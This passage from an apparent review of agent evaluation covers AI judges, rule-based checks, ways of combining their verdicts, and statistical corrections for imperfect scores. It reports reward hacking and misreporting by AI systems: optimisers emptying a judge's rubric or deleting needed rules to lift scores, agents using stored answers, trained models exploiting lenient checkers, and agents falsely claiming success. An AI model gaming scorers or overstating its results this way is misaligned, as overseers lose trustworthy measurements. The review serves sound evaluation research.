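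Cao and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts in three ways. For two kinds of error, unnecessary actions and forbidden ones, a program compared the agent's actions with those in the answer key. It found an extra action in 215 of the 238 cases the judge had flagged (90%). For the other kinds, people reviewed 150 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 134 (89%). The researchers also read all 131 airline episodes that had passed the benchmark's check but failed the gate, and concluded that 94% to 95% contained real violations. The false positives included differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable".

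All three methods start from violations the judge reported, so they measure how often those reports were right, not how many violations the judge missed. False reports can't explain the main result. If a tenth of the rejected retail successes were actually clean, Mistral's gated score would rise to about 0.21 and Kimi's to about 0.30, and their order would stay the same.

Missed violations are a bigger concern for GPT-5, because it judged its own episodes. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed its own coding errors far more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had the smallest drop of the three agents, which may be because it overlooked its own violations or because it followed the rules better. To find out, somebody would have to search for violations in the episodes it passed.

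### Web tasks, where the checks are too strict

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared outcome checks and AI judges with human experts on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Four models made the attempts, and the tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on a forum and filling in company forms. Six experts decided whether each attempt had succeeded. Where a second expert labelled the same attempts, the two agreed on 89.3% of them.

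The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that people agreed with that share of their passes. Their recall was 55.9%, so they marked as failures 44% of the episodes that people considered successful. The most precise of the 12 AI judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

In one example, the rule wrongly failed an agent that was asked to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park". In another, the judge wrongly passed an agent that was asked to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

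| WebArena success rate | People | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the AI judge overstated every agent's success and the rule-based check understated it. Both put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, while human labels put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Averaging the two scores would still put Qwen ahead, although the gaps come from only a few episodes.

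The judges in this study were much worse at detecting whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying products nobody had asked for. Experts found such actions in only about 7% of the episodes that GPT-4o mini flagged for them.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench's collection. They found that 10.7% were false fails and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as when a website required proof that the visitor was human. These are shares of failures, so they can't be compared directly with the 44%, which is a share of successes. If 250 of 1,000 episodes succeed, rules with the precision and recall that Lù and colleagues measured would wrongly fail 110 of those successes, which is 13% of the roughly 833 episodes the rules fail.

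The error is just as one-sided on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people reviewed every episode the benchmark's scripts had passed and found no false passes. Among the episodes the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 false fails and the other found 35. In one false fail, the agent had added the correct column to a spreadsheet in position D, but the script checked only column C.

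Newer judges can be too strict as well. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement before scoring it. On two sets of human-labelled episodes, it passed only 1% and 8% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes. Changing only the model in an older judge, from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5.2, cut the share of failures it passed from 45% to 10% but raised the share of successes it missed from 24% to 44%.

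Rosset and colleagues also disputed 8 of 30 episodes that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful. If they are right, the rules missed fewer than 44% of real successes, and the early AI judges were even more lenient than they appeared.

### Comparing the agent's claim with the result

An agent's last message can also be checked against the outcome. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) does this after a benchmark has finished scoring. A program searches the last message for wording that claims success, then reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output. If the grader again finds a failure, the claim is false. This check doesn't use an AI judge, so a confident tone can't sway the verdict as it did in Advani's study of false success. An AI judge then decides how serious each false claim was.

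The researchers applied the method to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. On the 97 tasks they could regrade, confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge rated 29 of Sonnet's 55 as the milder kind, typically a statement that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures fell short.

Rerunning a grader also repeats its mistakes. Many of the coding tests that auditors examined were too strict. If such a test rejects a correct solution, an agent that honestly reports solving the task appears to have made a false claim.

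The Trust Layer applies three more checks to each recorded pass. The grader has to reproduce the pass, the answer has to come from work the agent did or material it could properly use, and five repeat runs have to agree. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 (22.6%) met all the conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 did (42.2%). Some of the other passes were still correct, because an agent that solves a task in three of five runs fails the agreement check but has still solved the task in those three.

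### Combining two verdicts

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 episodes are unsafe. An outcome check flags 60 of these and 18 of the 900 safe episodes. A judge flags 70 of the unsafe episodes and 90 of the safe ones. If the check and the judge make mistakes independently, combining their verdicts would give the following results.

| Rule | Unsafe episodes caught | Safe episodes flagged | Reported unsafe rate | Cases for a person |
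|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check alone | 60 | 18 | 7.8% | 0 |
| Judge alone | 70 | 90 | 16.0% | 0 |
| Either one flags | 88 | 106 | 19.4% | 0 |
| Both must flag | 42 | 2 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Disagreements go to a person | 88 | 2 | 9.0% | 150 |

Letting either scorer flag an episode reduces misses but increases false alarms. Hu and colleagues use this rule in SABER, where the judge can add violations but can't overturn one that the programmatic checks found. If a check mistakes a harmless command for a dangerous one, the error stands. The gate in *Beyond Task Completion* follows the same rule, since an episode has to satisfy both the benchmark and the judge. False alarms increase with each added scorer. If four checks each wrongly rejected 5% of good episodes independently, together they would reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

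Requiring both scorers to flag an episode has the opposite effect and suits cases where a false accusation would do serious harm. Sediqin and colleagues use this approach to detect agents that copied or made up an answer. They count an agent's admission of copying only if the trace of its work also fails to explain where the answer came from. Unclear cases go to an AI judge, and two of three votes are needed to find that the agent cheated. The researchers accept that some cheating will go undetected as a result.

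A person can reduce both kinds of error by reviewing the disagreements, but this takes time. In the example, the 150 cases include 46 unsafe episodes and 104 safe ones, and the last row assumes that the reviewer gets them all right. Dong and colleagues used this approach to audit 150 recorded failures, with two AI judges from different companies. People reviewed all 74 cases where the judges disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 where they agreed. This was 104 of the 150 cases, so the judges saved less than a third of the work.

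The reviewers in that audit did not see the AI verdicts, which is a sensible precaution. When Rosset and colleagues showed people their judge's reasoning, the people changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly all from success to failure. Many of these changes may have corrected real oversights, but in some cases people may have deferred to the judge.

Episodes on which the scorers agree also need checking. In the shop example, both scorers pass 12 unsafe episodes, which no reviewer would see under the last rule. If the check had also missed every unsafe episode that the judge missed, both would pass 30 unsafe episodes. A random sample of 30 from the 806 episodes that both passed would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 12 unsafe ones, so the shop would need a much larger sample to find them reliably.

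The rule for combining the judge's and the script's flags can also change which agent looks safer. If a flag from either one is enough to count an episode as unsafe, GPT-5 looks safer in OpenAgentSafety, with 66% of its episodes flagged compared with 79% of o3-mini's. If both must flag the episode, o3-mini looks safer, at 26% compared with 38% for GPT-5. The judge and the script disagreed on 106 of o3-mini's 198 episodes and 65 of GPT-5's 232, and people would have to review those episodes to settle the disagreements.

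## Reports from pilots and production, where the score steers the agent

Teams use scores to change agents as well as to rank finished ones. They keep whichever prompt scores best, or train a model to produce more of the outputs that score well. A scorer that is accurate enough for a report can fail when used this way, because a search for higher scores also finds the cases where the scorer is wrong.

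Suppose the shop's AI judge makes only one kind of mistake, passing an overpayment if the reply is especially polite. The current agent overpays on 5 of 100 test requests, and one of those replies is polite enough to pass. Measured compliance is therefore 96% instead of the true 95%, which is close enough for a monthly report. The shop then tries two new prompts.

| Prompt | True compliance | Judge's figure |
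|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 95% | 96% |
| "Check the limit before paying" | 97% | 97% |
| "Do everything you can to please the customer" | 88% | 99% |

If the shop keeps the prompt with the highest score, it gets the worst of the three agents, and the judge's error grows from 1 point to 11. The judge hasn't changed, but the new agent produces many more of the episodes that the judge gets wrong.

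A judge can also be too coarse to choose between candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. But choosing the top-scoring answer to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have given.

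Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Knowing that some prompts tend to get poor answers doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. In a separate test with pairs of answers, the judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared them directly and 21% when it scored them separately. A shop choosing between two prompts should therefore test whether its judge can tell apart two ways of handling the same request.

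### A reward that combines programs, labels and a judge

Sarkar designed REGLLM, a test harness for financial-compliance agents, so that the same scores could both evaluate and train an agent. The agent answers questions about the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. It can search the rules, cite a provision, give an answer or escalate to a qualified person. REGLLM reports six signals.

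| Signal | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | Whether the cited provisions exist | Program |
| Schema compliance | Whether the answer has the required format | Program |
| Source grounding | How many words the answer shares with its sources | Program |
| Escalation correctness | Whether the agent's decision matches the label | Task-level label |
| Constitutional alignment | Whether the answer follows a list of written principles | AI judge |
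| Unsafe-action rate | How often a breach of the runtime rules reaches the output | Program |

For training, REGLLM combines the first five into a reward, the number that training tries to raise:

reward = w_v × R_v + w_c × R_c − λ × (1 if the agent broke a runtime rule, otherwise 0).

R_v is the average of four checks, on citations, grounding, format and escalation. R_c is the judge's average mark on a sample of the principles, where "Yes" counts as 1.0, "Partial" as 0.6 and "No" as 0.3. The user sets the weights, and the table assumes both are 0.5. It also assumes that the agent broke no runtime rule and that the other three checks are perfect.

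| Episode | R_v | R_c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right escalation decision, judge says "Yes" throughout | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Missed escalation, judge says "Yes" throughout | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Right escalation decision, judge says "Partial" throughout | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.800 |
| Missed escalation, judge says "No" throughout | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.525 |

A missed escalation lowers the reward by 0.125, because it is one of four checks whose average makes up half the reward. Moving the judge's rating from "Partial" to "Yes" raises it by 0.2. REGLLM trains on pairs of episodes and treats the one with the higher reward as better. Training could therefore favor an episode that missed an escalation but was rated "Yes" over one that made the right decision but was rated "Partial".

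Giving 0.3 for a "No" narrows the range of the judge's marks and makes the reward misleading as a grade. The last episode in the table failed on escalation and on every principle, yet it received more than half of the maximum reward. The 0.3 doesn't change the order of episodes by itself, since every episode gets at least that much from the judge.

Escalated episodes also contain no answer for the other checks to score. If a missing answer scored 0 on all three, a correct escalation would have an R_v of 0.25, while an answer given when the agent should have escalated could have 0.75. A designer who considers missed escalations serious could give them a separate penalty, or set the whole reward to zero, as Cognition does for patches that fail a blocking criterion.

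Sarkar's first run tested a simple word-matching agent on 12 tasks. Adding a supervisor program, which blocks answers without a citation and escalates them, raised escalation recall from 0 to 0.67 and cut the unsafe-action rate from 0.33 to 0.08, or from four unsafe actions to one. About a quarter of the tasks called for escalation, so the recall figure is based on about three tasks, two of which the agent escalated with the supervisor's help. Even with the supervisor, the agent completed only three of the 12 tasks.

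Two further pilots trained a small Qwen model, with one kind of training aimed at better answers and the other at better escalation decisions. They tested the model on eight tasks, about two of which needed escalation.

| Escalation recall | Before training | After answer training | After escalation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 1.0 | 0.5 | Not tested |
| Pilot B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Answer training seems to make escalation worse in one pilot and fix it in the other. But with only two relevant tasks, one task moves recall from 1.0 to 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval for one success out of two spans about 1% to 99%. Even the untrained model scored differently in the two pilots, although Sarkar used the same code, tasks and random seed. Sarkar presents this variation as the main finding, and it is a fair warning about pilots this small.

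The supervisor never intervened in either pilot. It checks for answers without a citation. This check had helped a weak agent, but the slightly better Qwen model cited something every time it answered.

The pilots illustrate the difference between programs, labels and judges, but they don't test it. Sarkar generated the labels from templates, with only five templates for the cases that need escalation, and no expert reviewed the labels. A simple heuristic stood in for the AI judge. The pilots therefore can't show how contested labels or a biased judge would affect training.

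### When a model rewrites the prompts

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running automatic improvement loops in production. In these loops, one language model, the optimiser, rewrites another model's instructions, reruns the tests and keeps the version with the best score. Nine of the ten test suites covered legal and commercial documents, and the tenth covered code quality. Wahi groups the failures into four classes and counts eleven kinds, although the catalogue has twelve entries.

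| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | It rated a program's robustness 4 out of 5, though a memory leak would crash it under load. An expert gave it 1. |
| Harness | The agent gave correct answers in a new format, and the scoring script crashed. |
| Labels | A faulty import program turned violations into "compliant" cases. |
| Optimiser | It added the judge's favourite terms to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately. |

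Some agents also found stored answers and scored 100%, so Wahi now plants a test case that no honest agent can pass.

One of the harness failures involved a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. Its ratings differed from the reference by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and because the judge then had no criteria, it wrote free text instead of ratings. The scoring program found no ratings to read and silently recorded a 3 for every codebase. The average error fell to 0.92, so the loop chose the placeholder prompt.

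Giving every item the same safe score can produce a lower average error than rating them usefully. If experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, a judge that rates them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them correctly but has an average error of 1. Rating all three a 3 lowers the average error to 0.67 but doesn't show which codebase is best. Checking whether the ratings differed at all would have exposed the empty prompt.

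In the label failure, the human judgements were correct, but the program that converted them into labels introduced errors. Contract reviewers had recorded which clauses broke the rules. The program marked a clause as compliant if its record lacked a particular phrase, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It mislabelled one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the flag as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

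The same bug would have produced one wrong mark in a one-off evaluation, but in the loop it removed an ability the agent needed for every contract. Likewise, if the shop's label for the $400 request flipped to "handle without staff", an optimiser might delete the $200 limit. Setting cases aside for a final test wouldn't expose the damage if the same faulty program had labelled those too.

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its prompt, and compared six versions on 54 code directories. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the report.

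| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches with the reference, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Lower maximum rating for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Lower maximum rating for similar leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating instead of after | 28 | 0.57 |

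Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output worked where advice about its content failed. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Round 6 matched five more directories than round 5 and three more than the original, and each figure comes from a single run.

The reference ratings are another weakness. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. The table therefore shows how often one model agrees with another for most of the directories. Wahi acknowledges this and points out that it uses a language model in the way the report warns against.

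It also makes another result hard to interpret. The final prompt matched the human ratings on 12 of the 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning (80%) and on 16 of the other 39 (41%). The prompt may have fitted the tuning set too closely, or the drop may come from the change of labeller, since the engineers seem to have rated those same 15 directories.

### A veto for programs

Wahi's remedy is to let AI judges advise on a change without having the final say. A program first checks each proposed change. It normally allows at most two edits and one new example, rejects instructions to use tools, and confirms that the prompt still loads and asks for the same output format. An AI reviewer then decides whether the change looks sound and general. If both accept it, the system applies the change, reruns the tests and reverses it if the pass rate has fallen. With M for the program's verdict, T for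 the AI reviewer's and R for the pass rate, the loop keeps a change only if

M = 1, T = 1 and R(after) ≥ R(before).

The AI reviewer can therefore block a change that the program accepts, but can't approve one that the program rejects. Running the program first also uses the least compute, because the program needs almost none. In one run with full records of token use, the models that proposed and reviewed changes used about 15,000 tokens (fragments of text), and the tests used about 45 million.

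The format check should stop an emptied rubric, but the rule would probably not have prevented the deletion of the tax rules, which is a small, well-formed edit. Because the label was wrong, the deletion would raise the pass rate, and an AI reviewer that trusted the label would see a good reason for it. The programs in this rule check the form of a change and can't correct the standard that defines success.

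Wahi lists 13 automatic rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. In six of them, the program and the AI reviewer had both accepted a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading a change is a poor substitute for testing it. The 13 also include the emptied rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere in the report that only a human audit caught it. The count therefore does not reliably measure how much the rule achieved.

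Three other gaps remain. After a rejection, the optimiser gets up to three attempts to revise the change and can see the reviewer's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the prompt. The scan for tool instructions catches only the phrasings on its list. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, so one case changes the pass rate by more than 5 percentage points, about as much as rerunning the suite can.

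Small numbers also weaken the best evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence, but the gain on the held-out cases amounts to only two more passes.

### Habits that reached live products

A reward can also teach an agent to ask for help just to avoid the penalty for a bad edit. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* reports that part of the reward for Composer, its coding agent, depended on the edits the agent made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor had also left invalid tool calls out of the training data, and Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed that by counting invalid calls as failures.

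The clarifying questions would score well on some escalation metrics. An agent that asks about everything difficult has a low missed escalation rate, and only the needless escalation rate would show that it was avoiding work it could do.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often because a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

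The habit was harmless and easy to count by searching for the word "goblin". If a reward slightly favoured generous refunds, a habit of granting them could spread just as far, but searching for a single word would not reveal it.

Reports like these can show that a failure happens and how it happens, but not how often. One emptied rubric proves that an optimiser can improve a score by destroying the judge. Wahi came across these failures while doing other work, with models from a single family, and the 13 rejections don't include failures that the checks missed. Companies also choose which failures to publish. The failures that nobody notices are likely to be the ones that raise the score and leave the output looking normal.

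### Training the same model against different scorers

Researchers can isolate the scorer's effect by training the same model several times and changing only the scorer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues did this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), using a Qwen model and a set of maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One scorer was a set of rules that compared the final answer with the known correct answer. In two other set-ups, a small language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected.

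| Scorer during training | Best average score on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then a model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 |

The rules almost never passed a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, mostly because of unusual formatting. The off-the-shelf model recovered some of these, which probably explains the 2.3-point gain.

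Before the training run, the fine-tuned model looked like the better checker. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the version without fine-tuning, and the answers it passed were more often correct. But after about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned checker's scores rose sharply while those of a reference judge, GPT-4o, did not. The model in training had learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted, and the trained model's accuracy later collapsed. The 55.6 figure comes from the best point in the run.

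The second opinion applied only to rejected answers, so the only new errors it could introduce were false passes. Another model-based checker, trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, did not fail in this way and stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout.

An experiment with different scorers had almost the opposite result. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program's decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and how good each explanation was.

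One programmatic scorer checked whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers this score. If an agent's reasons for refusing a $400 refund are sufficient, they remain sufficient when it adds the customer's name and the colour of the table. The model trained on this score began to cite more features, up to eight or nine of the ten in one run. On test cases, its score was 0.94, but the true quality of its explanations had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact measure instead raised true quality to an average of 0.871.

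The one AI judge in the experiment did no measurable harm, with a final quality of 0.865. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the result comes from a single training run. The result still shows that a program can be easier to exploit than a judge if the program's errors raise the score and the model can learn to trigger them.

Random errors also did damage. When the scorer misread each feature 15% of the time, the final quality was 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, about as bad as with the generous scorer. But a developer would have seen that something was wrong, because the noisy scorer's own figures were also low, at 0.515 and 0.346, while the generous scorer gave near-perfect scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with other software and models, the generous scorer did harm every time, but the loss was much smaller, at 0.017 to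 0.096 compared with 0.218 at first.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from scoring errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model being trained can find and repeat them. One Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. But false passes that a model could learn to trigger sometimes caused a collapse, even when they were rare at first. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models and maths, and the review found no training studies of scorers for agents.

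Open-ended questions are closer to what AI judges face in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a rubric. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the judge's newly credited rubric items a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

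| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items. But 39% of the first new credits it gave during training were wrong, because training had already begun to select for its mistakes. By the end, most of the apparent progress was false. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. A team that validates its judge only once, on outputs from before training, would miss this decline, so it also needs fresh human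 labels on the trained model's outputs.

Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular points, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. When the judges chose the better answer without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers, even to those from the model trained with the strong judge.

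## Statistical methods for correcting an imperfect score

A team can use a fresh sample of human labels to estimate how often its AI judge makes each kind of mistake, then correct the judge's pass rate for those mistakes. The arithmetic is simple, but with a weak judge the corrected rate can be so uncertain that averaging the human labels alone would give a better estimate.

### Working back from the observed pass rate

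Two rates describe a scorer that returns pass or fail. Its sensitivity is the share of good episodes it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad episodes it fails. If t is the true pass rate, the scorer's passes consist of good episodes it recognised and bad ones it let through:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

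t = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The correction's divisor is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

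Im's customer-service episodes provide two worked examples. Based on the human labels, the agents handled the task correctly in an estimated 56.8% of episodes. Im published the shares in the first two rows of the table, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes passed, as a share of all episodes | 39.9% | 13.1% |
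| Good episodes failed, as a share of all episodes | 1.8% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.968 | 0.768 |
| Specificity | 0.076 | 0.697 |
| Reported pass rate | 94.9% | 56.7% |
| Divisor | 0.045 | 0.464 |
| Change in the corrected rate per point of error in the reported rate | 22 points | 2 points |

For the small judge, the correction is (0.949 + 0.076 − 1) / 0.045, which gives 56.8% with unrounded figures. It must give this result because the observed pass rate of 94.9% and the error rates are estimated from the same 120 labelled episodes. However, the judge actually passed 2,065 of all 2,160 episodes, or 95.6%. With that observed rate, the formula gives a true pass rate of about 73%, so a difference of 0.7 points in the input changes the result by 16 points.

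Sol misjudged about one episode in four, but its raw score of 56.7% needs almost no correction because it wrongly passed about as many episodes as it wrongly failed. These errors would not cancel out for an agent with a different success rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Sol would give a score of 72% to an agent that was right 90% of the time and 40% to one that was right 20% of the time, so its raw scores understate the difference between good and bad agents.

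### Counting the uncertainty in the labels

A judge can score thousands of episodes, which makes the usual margin of error around its pass rate very small. That margin accounts only for which episodes were sampled. Lee and colleagues derive an interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are estimated from a limited number of human labels. In their simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels of true accuracy where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

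Intervals that reflect the full uncertainty in a corrected score can be wide. When Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4.1 mini's estimates of how often people preferred each of six chatbots, the average width of the intervals ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the chatbot.

The shop from the refund example would do no better. Its judge flagged 5 of 100 labelled episodes, including 3 of the 10 that people found unsafe, so the judge's specificity is 0.3 and its sensitivity is 88/90. Suppose the judge then scores 10,000 new episodes and again passes 95%. The correction gives a compliance rate of 90%, but it would give 84% if the judge had flagged 2 of the 10 unsafe episodes instead of 3, and 93% if it had flagged 4.

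### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid the small divisor by estimating the judge's average error directly. With the shop's figures, the method works as follows:

1. Average the judge's verdicts on the 10,000 unlabelled episodes, which gives 95%.
2. On the 100 labelled episodes, subtract the human pass rate from the judge's: 95% − 90% = 5 points. This difference is the rectifier.
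3. Subtract the rectifier from the first figure, which gives 90%.
4. Calculate a margin of error that covers both samples.

The margin in the last step is

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / 100 + variance of judge / 10,000).

On the labelled episodes, the judge's verdict minus the human verdict is +1 for the seven unsafe episodes the judge passed, −1 for the two safe ones it flagged and 0 for the rest. The variance of these differences is 0.0875, and the margin of error is 5.8 points. The method requires no assumption about how the judge works, but the labelled and unlabelled episodes must be random samples from the same population.

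If the judge is poor, this interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight for the shop's judge is about 0.5.

| Method | Estimated compliance | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 95% | ±0.4 points |
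| 100 human labels, no judge | 90% | ±5.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 90% | about ±14 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 90% | ±5.8 points |
| The same, with the best weight | 90% | ±5.4 points |

The raw score has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Although the judge agreed with people on 91% of the labelled episodes, using 10,000 of its verdicts reduced the margin by at most half a point compared with using the human labels alone.

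The Rogan-Gladen margin is so much wider because the method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence that people passed 90 of the 100. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It also shows that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method has a smaller variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

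### How many labels a judge can save

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. More verdicts pin down the judge's average, but only more labels can pin down how far that average is from the human one. For the shop's judge, the formula gives 1.17, so 100 labels do the work of 117. For Im's judges it gives 1.01 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.27 for Sol, and for the database comparison 1.68.

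Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. They had in mind new models that may be better than any available judge, but the limit can also apply to very safe agents, even when the judge is accurate. The safer the agent, the more accurate a judge must be for the factor to exceed 2. If an agent behaves safely in 99% of episodes, a judge that agrees with people 98% of the time can at best halve the number of labels needed.

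In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far lower. The limit applies to unbiased estimates from randomly chosen labels. A team can avoid it if judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to look for an API key in an email, or if the team selects which episodes to label more carefully than by random choice.

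*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested both AI judges and smarter sampling. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU question set. With a Rogan-Gladen correction for the judge's errors, only 6 of the 56 pairings of a judge with a judged model needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample would. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama 3.1 8B, which made each human label as informative as 1.45 labels from a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as not using it. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pairing saved any labels.

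These figures are lower than the limit from Dorner and colleagues partly because the best-weighted method can fall back on the human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen correction can't. They are optimistic in another way, because Choi and colleagues assume that the team can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label, and they leave out the work of finding those answers.

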